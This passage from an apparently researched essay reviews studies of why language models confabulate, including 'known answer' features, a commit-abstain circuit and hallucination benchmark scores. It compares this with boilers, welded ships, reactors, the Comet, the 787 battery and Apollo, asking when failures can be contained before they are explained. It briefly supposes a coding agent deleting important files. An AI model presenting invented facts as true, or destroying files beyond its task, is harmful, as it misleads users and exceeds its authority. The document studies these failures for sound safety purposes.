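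This suggests how a confabulation can happen without anyone intervening in the model. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that he didn't write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, although the model didn't have the answer. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer the question about Karpathy too.

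So the model had treated a familiar name as a sign that it could recall the fact. This helps explain the false citations that the statistical theory did not account for. An author's name can be very familiar to the model even when the link between the author and a title is weak, and a test for familiarity will then let the model answer. If this explanation is right, false citations should cluster around well-known people with many plausible papers, which a developer can check.

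Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They say that their method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are successes. To get interesting effects, they had to activate the features much more strongly than the model itself does. On their account, activating the "unknown name" features should have made the model refuse the question about Jordan, but it did not.

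### The commit-abstain circuit

If a model has some internal sign that it can't answer a question, why does it answer anyway? In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how models decide whether to answer, using ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (weights). They gave the models a mix of answerable questions, questions with no definite answer, and questions about documents that lacked the necessary information.

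Just before a model writes its first token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Some tokens typically begin an admission of ignorance, such as "I don't know". Nguyen and colleagues put these in a set *A* and all the others in a set *C*. They then define the margin for a question *x* as

Δ(*x*) = (highest logit in *C*) − (highest logit in *A*)

The model leans toward answering when the margin Δ is zero or more and toward abstaining when it is negative. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25 and answered.

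The margin carries information about whether a question is answerable. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one has the higher margin about 81% of the time, averaged over models and tests. But the margin had the wrong sign for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 9B to 41% for Gemma 4B. These figures come from the first token only, but the sign of the margin matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

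Because the margin is nearly a sum of contributions from the model's components, researchers can ask which components matter. Nguyen and colleagues attached a dial to each component and tuned the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They did this twice, once with pressure to turn every dial up and once with pressure to turn every dial down. A component counts as promoting commitment if its dial stayed up despite the downward pressure, and as promoting abstention if its dial stayed down despite the upward pressure. About 5% of components in a typical model met either test.

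The commitment components tend to sit in earlier layers than the abstention components. The push toward answering has already built up by the time the push toward abstention begins, and the later push is often too weak to reverse it.

Some of the paper's own results complicate this picture. When the researchers removed the commitment components, the models became more likely to answer, with 31.7% of decisions flipping towards answering and 3.4% towards abstaining. Nguyen and colleagues think this is because those components also carry most of the distinction between answerable and unanswerable questions, so the commitment and abstention components can't simply be working against each other. Engineers also can't just boost the abstention components, because a moderate boost cut wrongful answers from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%.

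Reading the circuit's activity worked better than intervening on it. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network to decide from that activity whether the model should answer. It made the right choice 81.4% of the time, 12.2 points better than the model's own margin, and cut wrongful abstentions to 12.7%. A similar network that read the same number of randomly chosen components did no better than the margin, which is good evidence that the circuit is real. The evidence that the circuit is useful is weaker, because HaMI, an existing detector that doesn't use it, averages about 79% on the same tests. Most of the gain is therefore available without the explanation. The circuit-based network also helped with two unfamiliar sets of questions, and with larger models of 27 and 35 billion parameters, though by only 6 or 7 points.

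The bigger limitation is that Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to questions that have an answer. This excludes wrong answers about an obscure person's birthday or Karpathy's papers, and most of o3's errors on PersonQA.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) gives a further reason for caution. Kazei tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 factual questions, including obscure ones whose answers were probably in its training data. The model got about two-thirds of the obscure questions wrong and never declined to answer one. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions mentioned a year. Its refusals seem to have depended much more on the date than on whether it could answer correctly.

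Kazei then pushed the model's internal state toward refusal. This made the model begin with the opening words of a refusal every time, but only about a third of these openings led to refusals, and inserting the words directly into the output worked equally well. This result matters for the commit-abstain margin, which is also based on the first token. That token predicts very well what an undisturbed model will do, but an intervention that changes it may not change the decision. Kazei also looked for a feature specific to confabulation and found none. He interprets confabulation as the normal process of answering with the fact missing, and if he is right, there may be no faulty part to find.

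### What today's scores measure

A developer without a full explanation can still count, and the counts for current models are easy to misread. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, asks factual questions about business, health, law, software and other fields. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports three numbers. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The net score runs from −100 to 100, and in effect subtracts the percentage wrong from the percentage right, with no penalty for declining. The hallucination rate is

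wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The denominator leaves out the questions the model answered correctly, so the rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one.

Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, leads on accuracy with 79% and on net score with 67. Out of 100 questions, it gets 79 right and about 79 − 67 = 12 wrong, and it declines or only partly answers the other 9. Its hallucination rate is 12/(12 + 9), or about 57%. (With unrounded scores, it could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.) This doesn't mean that most of its answers are invented, since it gives a wrong answer to 12% of all questions, and about 13% of its full answers are wrong. But someone who asks only about things the model doesn't know will get a wrong answer more often than not.

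Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, is third at 8%. On an older version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, which is even smaller. A model can get a low rate by declining mainly the questions it would get wrong or by declining nearly all questions, and one that declined every question would score zero. A useless model could therefore easily meet a release condition based only on this rate.

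Models are improving on the combined measure. On the older version, Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67% and a net score of 43, which implies 24 wrong answers per 100 and a hallucination rate of around 73%. Fable 5.2 makes half as many errors on a revised version, from which Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. We can't tell from these scores whether Anthropic removed a cause of confabulation or only taught the model more facts.

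Under the stricter scoring rule, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 3 × 12 = 43 points at a penalty of 3, and 79 − 9 × 12 = −29 at a penalty of 9. It would be worth consulting where a mistake does three times as much harm as a right answer does good. Where a mistake does nine times as much harm, as it might in a hospital, it would be better not to consult the model, at least if it answered the same questions as before.

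### What nobody has explained yet

Researchers don't agree on what they are counting. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) separates confident errors into two kinds. Some disappear when the question is reworded, in which case the model has the fact but fails to use it. Others persist under every wording tried, probably because the fact is absent or out of reach, and the paper reserves "confabulation" for these. About ten rewordings are enough to sort most questions, although a further rewording might still produce the right answer.

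In a re-evaluation of 14 published methods on two models, the fixes worked far better on errors that rewording can correct. The detectors flagged answers that openly expressed doubt more readily than confident errors, which is nearly the opposite of what users need. Only 35% of the hallucination papers audited in the same work defined the term as confident error. A developer that reports a falling hallucination rate may therefore have fixed only the easier errors, which a single rate would not reveal.

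The internal accounts also cover only models well below the frontier. Haiku 3.5 was a lightweight model two years ago, the commit-abstain work goes up to 35 billion parameters, and Kazei's largest model has 4 billion. None of these studies examined Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, and whether their findings hold for much larger models is a separate question. Current models also do much of their work by reasoning at length before they answer, but Nguyen and colleagues measured a preference before the first word, and they describe what happens during generation as only partially characterized.

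Confabulation is least well explained in long agent tasks. All the accounts so far concern one question and one answer, but an agent preparing a legal memo may make hundreds of factual claims, and it can build later steps on an early mistake. If each of 100 claims had an independent 1% chance of being false, the memo would have a 63% chance of containing at least one falsehood. But the claims aren't independent, and nobody has a good model of how they depend on each other. Searching the web or a set of files helps, but Kalai and colleagues note that ordinary scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search doesn't find an answer.

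Testers have started to check for confabulation. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, with 120 private tasks across 24 practice areas. It now checks each piece of work against the source documents and gives no credit if it finds a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other requirement. A law firm can learn from the results how often an agent's memos contain something invented, but finding out why would take a forensic investigation of the run.

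## Boilers, ships and reactors built larger before their failures were understood

Engineers have often had to decide, as AI developers do now, whether to build a larger version of a working machine whose failures they could count but not explain. They had commercial or military reasons to go ahead. High-pressure boilers, welded ships and nuclear power plants were all built larger before anyone understood how they failed. We know what people believed at the time, what they did before the failures were explained, and how long the explanations took.

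### How size exposes a hidden weakness

In *Structural Accidents and Their Causes* (1977), Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker looked for a pattern in the collapses of the Dee Bridge in England (1847), the Tay Bridge in Scotland (1879), the Quebec Bridge in Canada (1907) and the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in the United States (1940). They argued that in each case designers had kept extending a type of bridge that worked, until some effect that had barely mattered in the early bridges grew large enough to bring one down. The designers had followed accepted methods, but those methods didn't cover the way the larger bridge behaved.

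Weight is the simplest example. If an engineer doubles every dimension of a beam, it weighs eight times as much but its cross-section is only four times as large, so the stress from its own weight doubles. A small bridge can survive a careless estimate of its weight. At Quebec, the designers lengthened the main span without properly recalculating the weight, and the bridge collapsed during construction. At Tacoma Narrows, the designers neglected the effect of wind, which had caused fewer problems for shorter and stiffer bridges.

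We can't infer from four collapses how often designers scaled up a bridge design safely, but the collapses do show that a good record at one size can be weak evidence about a larger one. A bridge engineer can at least list the forces on a structure and work out which grows fastest, but nobody can yet write such a list for a language model.

### High-pressure boilers

James Watt's steam engines ran at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Higher pressure would have made them more powerful and cheaper to run, but Watt opposed it because he expected explosions. Soon after his patent expired in 1800, Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England built high-pressure engines. Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, tells the story as a warning to programmers in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*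 (2021).

The first widespread use of the new engines was on steamboats, and Watt turned out to be right. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848 killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097. The part that exploded was the boiler. In a cylindrical boiler, the stress in the wall is roughly

stress = pressure × radius / wall thickness

so raising the pressure from 10 to 100 pounds multiplies the stress by ten unless the builder makes the wall thicker or the boiler narrower. Corrosion thins the wall over time, and overheating weakens it.

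Engineers quickly learned how steam behaves in an engine's cylinder, but they knew little about how pressure builds in a boiler or why boilers explode. One of many theories was that water touching red-hot iron broke down into hydrogen, which then exploded. Another was that water entering a hot, nearly dry boiler flashed into steam and burst it. Some people blamed electricity, and *The Manufacturer and Builder*, a trade magazine, was still refuting that idea in March 1872, according to the museum page *Boiler Explosions*.

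People tried to prevent boiler explosions long before they understood them. In about 1817, a panel appointed by Philadelphia's city council could not determine why boilers exploded, but it still recommended regular testing and two safety valves, one of them locked to prevent tampering. The state legislature ignored the proposal, as Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* recounts. Manufacturers did add safety valves, and lead plugs that were supposed to melt when a boiler overheated, but explosions kept increasing. According to Leveson, this was because the engineers who designed these devices didn't fully understand what happened inside a boiler and wrongly assumed that operators would be careful. Operators had little training and could get more work done by overriding the safety devices.

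The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia began a six-year study of boiler explosions around 1830. The federal government paid for the apparatus with its first research grant for technology. The investigators built a small boiler with glass windows and used it to test the popular theories. When they injected water into hot, dry steam, for example, the pressure fell, the opposite of what the flash theory predicted. They published guidelines for safer construction and recommended that Congress regulate boilers.

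Congress passed a weak law in 1838 that set no criteria for inspections and no qualifications for engineers, and the explosions continued. A much stronger law in 1852 required boiler tests and safety valves, introduced licensing and created an inspection service. Explosions fell sharply at first, but how much the law contributed is disputed, because steamboat travel had been getting safer per mile for decades. Some of the inspectors' requirements were also contentious, including the Evans safety guard, which *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) treats as a failure of scientific technology.

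The 1852 law covered only steamboats. In 1905, boiler explosions killed 383 people in the United States and 14 in Britain, which had enforced higher standards. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers issued its first boiler code in 1914–15. An effective steamboat law had taken half a century, and a general standard took more than a century.

The 1852 law reduced boiler explosions before anyone fully understood how boilers generate steam, which by Leveson's account didn't happen until well after the middle of the century. The law could do this partly because boilers allow a very good test. An inspector fills the boiler with cold water and pumps the pressure above the working level. If the boiler holds, it will very likely hold at the lower working pressure too, at least until corrosion weakens it. Testers have no comparable way to overload a language model. They can ask harder questions,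 but a model that answers a hard chemistry question without making anything up may still make up a person's birthday.

The failed safety devices are a closer parallel to AI. Their designers misunderstood what happened inside the boiler and expected too much of its operators. A developer that tells users to check a model's answers makes a similar assumption about people who use the model to save time. However, a defect in a language model is present in every copy, while a defective boiler endangered only the people near it.

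### Welded ships

During the Second World War, the United States needed to build cargo ships faster than the enemy could sink them. It adopted an old British design for a riveted steamer for its Liberty ships, but had new shipyards weld most of the joints. The first Liberty ship took 244 days from the laying of the keel to delivery, and by 1944 the average was about 42, according to a draft of *Investigation of the National Defense Program* (1944) by the Senate Special Committee Investigating the National Defense Program.

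The Navy had introduced welding gradually since the early 1920s, starting with less important parts, and it still riveted selected joints on its largest warships. Merchant shipbuilders had welded mostly small ships and barges until about 1936. The bodies responsible for ship standards judged this experience sufficient to go ahead with large welded hulls. The small all-welded ships performed very well, but some of the large ones cracked.

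In January 1943, the tanker *Schenectady* broke in half in harbor at Portland, Oregon. The tanker *Esso Manhattan* did the same at sea that spring, and the Secretary of the Navy appointed a board to investigate. The board's interim report, printed in the U.S. Coast Guard's *Proceedings of the Merchant Marine Council* (1944), counted fractures in 432 of 2,993 ships, about 14%. The fractures were potentially serious in 95 ships, and six ships were lost. By the final report in 1946, the count had reached 970 of 4,694 ships, or 21%, according to the British welding organization TWI. Docs Populi's *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser's WWII ship quality*, which argues that the wartime fleet was impressively safe, reports that eight ships were lost at sea and 26 people died.

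Engineers at first put much of the blame on welders. They had an interest in this diagnosis, because their proposed remedy was to give engineers more authority over the shipyard workforce (Tassava 2003, *Weak Seams*). The diagnosis was partly right. An official analysis of 2,504 fractures, cited in a UNC Charlotte case study, attributed 25% to bad workmanship alone, 20% to bad workmanship combined with inadequate design, and the remaining 55% to designs so poor that perfect welding would have done little to help.

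In 1944 the board knew that nearly all the cracks began at a notch, such as a square corner or an imperfect weld, and that most appeared in heavy seas, near-freezing weather or both. But it didn't know how much the steel, the stresses locked in by welding and the stiffness of welded joints each contributed. Almost all the steel had met its specifications, which covered strength and ductility but not *notch sensitivity*, the tendency to snap at a notch instead of stretching. Nobody buying steel for these ships had recognized that this property mattered.

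Riveting had made notch sensitivity less dangerous. A crack in a riveted hull usually stopped at the edge of the plate, because the next plate was a separate piece of steel. A welded hull is effectively one piece, so a crack could run across the deck and down the sides. Sibly and Walker found a similar pattern in bridges, although in ships the switch to welding mattered as well as the increase in size.

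The board acted before it had a full explanation. It reported orders for four riveted joints along the deck of each Liberty ship, so that a running crack would stop at the edge of a joint. Owners also received instructions to improve the corners and distribute ballast better. The ships kept sailing while the yards did this work. According to UNC Charlotte, 127 ships suffered a fracture of the most serious class during the war, and none of them had crack-stopping devices. This suggests the devices helped, but it isn't a controlled experiment, because ships were getting other improvements at the same time.

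The 1946 report attributed the failures to the combination of notches and steel that was notch-sensitive at operating temperatures. Two years later another tanker, the *Capitan*, broke in two after the air temperature fell from 69°F to about 35°F in half a day. The US government's Ship Structure Committee called riveted straps "admittedly only a defensive solution" in a letter published with Williams and Meyerson's *Investigation of Fracture in the T1 Tanker Capitan* (1949), but research had found no other remedy for existing ships.

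From the late 1940s, the societies that classify ships began to tighten their rules for the steel in new ships. They later required impact tests, which measure how much energy a notched bar absorbs when a pendulum breaks it. Researchers took longer to reproduce the failure in the laboratory. In 1958, 15 years after the *Schenectady* broke, *Static Brittle-Fracture Initiation at Net Stress 40% of Yield* (Mylonas, Drucker and Brunton) reported the first controlled brittle fracture of unwelded plate at average stresses well below the level at which steel normally begins to stretch permanently. Tougher steel didn't end the problem. *Structural Integrity in Merchant Ships* attributes brittle failures in 1972 and 1977 more to other factors than to the steel's toughness.

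The welded ships are probably the best historical case against insisting on an explanation. The board believed that the country could not have built ships so quickly without welding, and a long halt might have led to far more than 26 deaths. Containing the cracks also seems to have worked, because engineers knew where a crack would go and could put a barrier in its path. But nobody knows in advance where to put a barrier against a false claim in an AI agent's work.

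Cracks also gave plenty of warning. For every ship lost, more than a hundred others had cracked and survived, and surveyors could examine them. A harmless made-up detail in a model's output gives AI developers a similar warning, but only if someone notices it. Developers also have to assume that harmless and dangerous failures share a cause, as they mostly did in ships.

The steel tests are a more worrying precedent. The steel passed because the specification left out the property that later proved decisive. Tests that score a language model only on accuracy have a similar gap, because they ignore abstention.

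### Nuclear reactors

In 1963 General Electric agreed to build the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek nuclear plant in New Jersey for a fixed price of $66 million. It expected to lose money on the plant but hoped to attract other customers, and many orders soon followed. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's official history, designs grew from 500 to 800 to 1,000 megawatts during the late 1960s, while operating experience was limited to plants of about 200 megawatts or less. Engineers called this "design by extrapolation". By the time Oyster Creek began operating in 1969, the Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors until 1975, had issued construction permits for 38 larger reactors.

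AI developers do much the same when they train a successor before they have learned much from the current model's use. The AEC's staff also struggled to keep up, growing by about 50% between 1965 and 1970 while their licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600%.

Before any large reactor had melted down, engineers lost confidence that they knew how bad a meltdown could be. After a reactor shuts down, its fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6% or 7% of full power. If the cooling water escapes and nothing replaces it, the core melts. Experts believed that a small reactor's containment building would hold even then. In 1967 an AEC task force found that a severe accident could breach containment under some conditions. Safety therefore depended much more on the emergency cooling system, which nobody had tested at full scale.

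In tests on a small model in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, much of the emergency cooling water flowed out through the simulated break without reaching the core. The model was so unlike a commercial reactor that engineers couldn't agree on what the result meant. The AEC held public hearings on emergency cooling between January 1972 and July 1973 and announced new requirements that December. Companies had to show by calculation that the metal around the fuel would stay below 2,200°F in an accident. The calculations had to use deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including 20% more heat from radioactive decay than the standard estimate.

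This kind of safety margin is a sensible substitute for an explanation when engineers know which quantities matter and which direction is safer. Such a margin would be hard to set for confabulation. A developer could assume that a model errs twice as often in use as in tests, but nobody has shown that doubling the rate is pessimistic enough.

In March 1973 the AEC also announced a limit on the size of new plants. *Power Levels of Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (Atomic Energy Commission, 1973) set it at 3,800 megawatts of heat. A plant turns about a third of its heat into electricity, so this corresponded to roughly 1,300 megawatts of electricity, about the size of the largest designs at the time. The limit was meant to last until the industry had enough experience with large plants. It was also meant to make it easier to standardize designs and review them on time, which constant changes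 in size had made difficult.

In a December revision, the Atomic Energy Commission (1973) added that it would not accept applications for larger reactors before January 1, 1979, would give at least two years' notice before accepting any, and would then review the operating history of large plants. This is a rather vague release condition because it doesn't state what the operating history would have to show. Designers did eventually design larger reactors, and *Maximum licensable core power rating*, a discussion on Physics Forums, lists several of well over 4,000 megawatts.

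This is the closest historical precedent for a gate on scaling. The AEC let existing designs continue while it learned from them, and held back only the next increase in size. A limit on computing power could work similarly, but would be a weaker guide to danger. A reactor's thermal power largely determines how much heat an emergency system must remove, whereas better training methods can produce a more capable AI model with the same computing power. A pause to gain experience could be much shorter for AI, because a popular model can accumulate more use in a few weeks than a reactor does in years.

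The limit would not have prevented the worst American reactor accident. On March 28, 1979, about half the core melted in Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, a reactor well below 3,800 megawatts. The hearings had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, and holding back larger reactors had allowed time to study that danger. This accident began with smaller faults, including a valve that stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. There was no major release of dangerous radiation, according to the NRC.

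### Operating with an open safety question

The nuclear industry also developed a procedure for running plants with unsolved problems. On November 23, 1977, an NRC appeal board held in a ruling on the proposed River Bend plant in Louisiana that a reactor's safety report must explain how each significant unresolved safety question relates to that reactor's eventual operation. The staff could show that the problem was already solved for this design, that there was good reason to expect a solution before the plant started, or that the problem wouldn't matter for several years and other protections would be available if no solution came. A later ruling applied the requirement to operating licences.

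Congress then passed a law in December 1977 requiring the NRC to plan how it would deal with unresolved safety issues and report on its progress. The NRC reviewed more than 130 general problems and selected 17. One was *waterhammer*, a violent pulse of pressure in a pipe. By 1981 the NRC knew of more than 200 incidents, but most had caused minor damage and none had released radioactive material. The NRC sometimes acted before it had a complete answer. In 1975, for example, it made some reactors run at lower power because parts around their fuel were wearing.

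In 1981 the NRC reviewed 12 unresolved issues at the Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi and concluded that the plant could run safely before 11 of them were resolved. It hadn't finished reviewing the twelfth. That year the NRC's *Request for Additional Information Regarding the Status of Unresolved Safety Issues* (Schwencer, 1981) asked the owner of the Perry plant in Ohio what it was doing to investigate each issue, what interim measures it had taken and what it would do if the research didn't produce the expected result.

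An AI developer could answer the same questions about confabulation without a full explanation of it. In a River Bend-style statement, OpenAI would have had to justify releasing o3 before it had finished researching the model's invented answers, and say what it would do if that research failed. The comparison is weaker for training runs, because the NRC staff could examine a detailed reactor design before construction, while a developer's plans for a training run don't reveal how the resulting model will fail.

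A written justification can also make it easier to leave a problem unsolved. One of the issues open at Grand Gulf was the reliability of the emergency sump, which collects water so that pumps can send it back through the reactor. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reported that the NRC had declared the sump problem resolved eleven years earlier and that the problem had reappeared four times since. It also counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that at least 62 plants had still not put in place. POGO was a harsh critic of the NRC, and a missing improvement doesn't prove that a plant was unsafe. But some of the official solutions dated back to 1978, so an AI developer's permission to operate with an open safety question should probably expire unless somebody checks that the promised work has been done.

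## Aircraft and spacecraft returned to service without a known cause

The owners of boilers, welded ships and reactors mostly kept them running while engineers looked for the cause of a failure. Airlines and space agencies are more likely to stop flying and then have to decide whether to resume before anyone has found the cause. An AI developer that has withdrawn a model or paused a training run faces much the same decision.

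### The Comet

In May 1952 the British-built de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner to carry passengers on a scheduled service. It cruised about twice as high as other airliners, so its cabin had to withstand about 50% more pressure than theirs. On January 10, 1954, a Comet broke up in good weather near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. Its operator, the British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), immediately suspended its Comet passenger services.

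The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) describes how Comets returned to service. A committee from the airline BOAC, the manufacturer de Havilland and the Air Registration Board, which set aircraft safety standards, listed everything that might have gone wrong, including vibrating control surfaces, gusts, faulty controls, metal fatigue, a burst window and an engine fire. The committee thought fire the most likely. Engineers made many modifications, including fitting steel plates around the turbines in case a blade broke loose, although they had no record of that ever happening.

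Metal fatigue is the gradual cracking of metal under a load that comes and goes. The committee worried about fatigue in the wings but not in the cabin, because de Havilland had already pressurized a section of cabin 18,000 times, and a Comet was expected to make only about 10,000 flights in its working life.

Lord Brabazon, who chaired the Air Registration Board, told the minister that the modifications were meant "to cover every possibility that imagination has suggested". A separate advisory body, the Air Safety Board, acknowledged that nobody had found a satisfactory cause. But it saw no reason to restrict the Comet, because everyone had done all that was humanly possible. Passenger flights resumed on March 23. Sixteen days later a second Comet crashed near Naples, at about the same height and flight time as the first. BOAC stopped flying Comets again, and this time the government withdrew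 the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness.

### The water tank

The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research center, put a whole Comet in a tank of water and pumped more water in and out of the cabin to imitate the pressure changes of flight. The engineers used water because a cabin filled with compressed air would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb when it burst, probably destroying the evidence. The aircraft had already made 1,230 pressurized flights. After the equivalent of 1,830 more, the cabin split open, starting at the corner of a window.

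The Comet in the tank had therefore lasted about 3,060 flights, but the one lost near Elba had made only 1,290 and the one lost near Naples only 900. Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, thought two such early failures improbable if 3,000 flights was a typical life, though he couldn't suggest another cause. The investigators replied that structures built to the same drawings vary a great deal. At high stress, the longest-lived can last at least nine times as long as the shortest-lived, and for these three Comets the ratio was only 3.4.

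Wreckage from the seabed provided better evidence. The investigators reasoned that a bursting cabin would have thrown some large pieces clear, so they extended the search back along the flight path toward Rome. An Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the cabin roof with signs of fatigue at the corner of a window. Paint marks and scratches on the wings showed that parts of the cabin had hit them while the wings were still attached. The investigators had thus used their explanation to find new evidence, as well as to account for what they already had. They could do much less for the Naples crash, which had left almost no wreckage to examine. The minister told Parliament that the court had no positive answer for that crash (Hansard, 1955).

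The court thought de Havilland's cabin section had survived 18,000 cycles at least partly because the company had earlier pressurized it twice to double the working pressure. This had probably stretched the metal slightly at the window corners, where the stress was highest, and left it under less stress at normal pressure. Comets in service had never had this treatment, so the test section was stronger than the aircraft it represented. The test had ended with a fatigue failure at the corner of a window, but de Havilland paid more attention to the number of cycles than to where the metal broke. The court thought this reasonable given what engineers knew at the time, and it blamed nobody for the accident.

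Keeping the Comet grounded in March would have given the investigators more wreckage to study before it flew again. The front of the cabin from the Elba crash reached them on April 15, three weeks after flights had resumed. They eventually recovered about 70% of the aircraft, far more than anyone had expected when the government let the Comet fly, and by September they had written up the cause. But the second crash helped them find it. They turned to cabin fatigue mainly because the two accidents were so similar and the modifications seemed to have ruled out many other causes. A longer grounding might have saved the second aircraft, but the explanation might then have taken longer.

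### The Boeing 787 battery

On January 7, 2013, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in an empty Boeing 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later, a battery of the same model overheated on an All Nippon Airways 787 over Japan, and the pilots made an emergency landing. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded American 787s the same day, and regulators elsewhere followed.

Boeing had estimated that a battery cell would vent hot gas about once in 10 million flight hours. The whole fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours when the second battery failed, according to the US accident investigators' report, *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (NTSB, 2014). If Boeing's estimate had been right and the failures independent, the chance of two failures in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000.

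The estimate relied on about 14,000 industrial cells of similar design, none of which had failed. The battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had not analyzed whether those cells worked under similar conditions. Boeing also relied on a single test in which GS Yuasa short-circuited one cell of a battery by driving a nail through it. The cell smoked, but its neighbors did not vent. However, the battery was an early version and lacked a ground wire connecting its case to the aircraft's structure. After the incidents, JTSB (2014), the Japanese accident investigation board, reported nail tests with and without the ground wire. The battery went into *thermal runaway*, an uncontrollable rise in temperature, only when the wire was connected. JTSB concluded that the original test had underestimated what a short circuit could do.

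Neither investigation found how the short circuits began. The NTSB knew that one had started in cell 5 or cell 6 of the Boston battery and that the heat had spread to the other cells, but the fire had destroyed the evidence of its cause. Its investigators saw several possible sources at GS Yuasa's factory, including metal particles from welding and wrinkles in the cells' wound layers. In Japan, investigators traced the overheating to cell 6 but couldn't determine how the short circuit developed, according to NDTV's *Japan probe comes up empty on Dreamliner battery problems*.

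The FAA let the 787 fly again in April 2013, well before either investigation had finished. Boeing had made three sets of changes. The first, including a narrower operating voltage range, made a cell less likely to fail. The second added insulation between the cells, so that one failure would be less likely to spread. The third put the whole battery in a sealed stainless steel enclosure connected to a titanium duct. If the battery overheated, the pressure would burst a thin metal disc and the hot gas would leave the aircraft through the duct.

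A battery failure tested the enclosure within nine months. On January 14, 2014, a cell failed in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Narita airport near Tokyo, according to Japan's civil aviation bureau (JCAB, 2014). JCAB found that one of the eight cells had ruptured. There was brownish residue around the vent on the underside of the aircraft but no damage next to the enclosure. HeraldNet's *787 battery produces smoke again* (2014) quotes Boeing as saying that the improvements "appear to have worked as designed". Boeing had an interest in saying so, but JCAB's findings are good evidence that the new design could contain the failure of one cell. The event was a much weaker test of whether the enclosure could contain a fire in all eight cells during a flight.

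### Why one substitute failed and the other held

The Comet's modifications could work only if the engineers had guessed the right cause. They had considered both fatigue and a burst cabin, but not fatigue of the cabin itself, so the long list of other things they fixed didn't much help. Boeing also tried to prevent short circuits by guessing at their causes, and the Narita event suggests that it didn't completely succeed. But the enclosure didn't depend on those guesses, because a battery gives off the same kind of heat and gas whether it overheats from a metal particle or a wrinkle, and the duct carries them away.

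The battery failure could be contained for three reasons. First, the engineers knew where it would happen, so they could build a box around the battery. Second, they could produce the failure on purpose, even without knowing why cells fail in service. The NTSB recommended that certification tests force one cell into thermal runaway, with the battery installed as it would be on the aircraft, under the conditions that produce the worst outcome. Third, the aircraft could fly without the battery for long enough to land. Nobody could have contained the Comet's failure in this way, because the part that failed was the passenger cabin.

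AI developers can judge whether containment can take the place of an explanation by causing the failure deliberately and checking that it does no harm. For example, a developer who worries that a coding agent might delete important files for reasons nobody understands can give the agent a copy of the files, order it to delete everything and check that the originals survive. Confabulation is harder to contain. A developer could check every claim against a reliable source, but only where such a source exists, and a person who has one may not need the model's answer.

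The Comet's cabin and the 787's battery had both passed tests, as had the steel in the welded ships. The cabin and battery tests differed from the aircraft in ways that mattered, but nobody understood either failure well enough to recognize this.

### Apollo's rule

NASA demanded more explanation in the Apollo program. Low, the program's spacecraft manager, writes in *What Made Apollo a Success?* that engineers had to understand every failure and, where relevant, take corrective action. This included failures of identical parts in other programs. The first five crewed flights produced 116 anomalies, with between 8 (Apollo 8) and 38 (Apollo 10) per flight. Low writes that his teams satisfactorily closed every one before the next flight, though they usually had only about six weeks.

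On Apollo 10, the temperature of a fuel cell, which generated electricity for the spacecraft, swung up and down in lunar orbit. The swings set off an alarm but did no harm. George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft program, argued that unless engineers knew the cause, they couldn't be sure the swings would always stay small. Through tests and analysis, engineers found that a minor disturbance could start the swings when the power load was high enough and the temperature low enough, and that the swings could not grow beyond a certain size. NASA then wrote a procedure to stop them and flew Apollo 11.

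In this case, NASA determined how bad another episode could be by analyzing the mechanism, which it could not have done from one harmless episode alone. Low thought the same problem might have taken a year or more as a research project. It took weeks on Apollo because the people who had designed and built the fuel cell could work on it full time and run a complete one on the ground.

The rule was not absolute in practice. Arabian's *Action on Mission Evaluation and Flight Anomalies* describes how NASA's evaluation team studied each anomaly until it clearly understood the mechanism, but it also describes an Apollo 11 display in which one segment of a number would not light up. The engineers found several possible causes and no history of any of them. They classified it as a random failure and took no corrective action, since the crew had other equipment and procedures to fall back on. Arabian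 gives only a most probable cause for another anomaly, in which a panel tore off an adapter during the uncrewed Apollo 6 launch. NASA changed the inspections, added cork to keep the panels cooler and drilled small holes to let out trapped gas.

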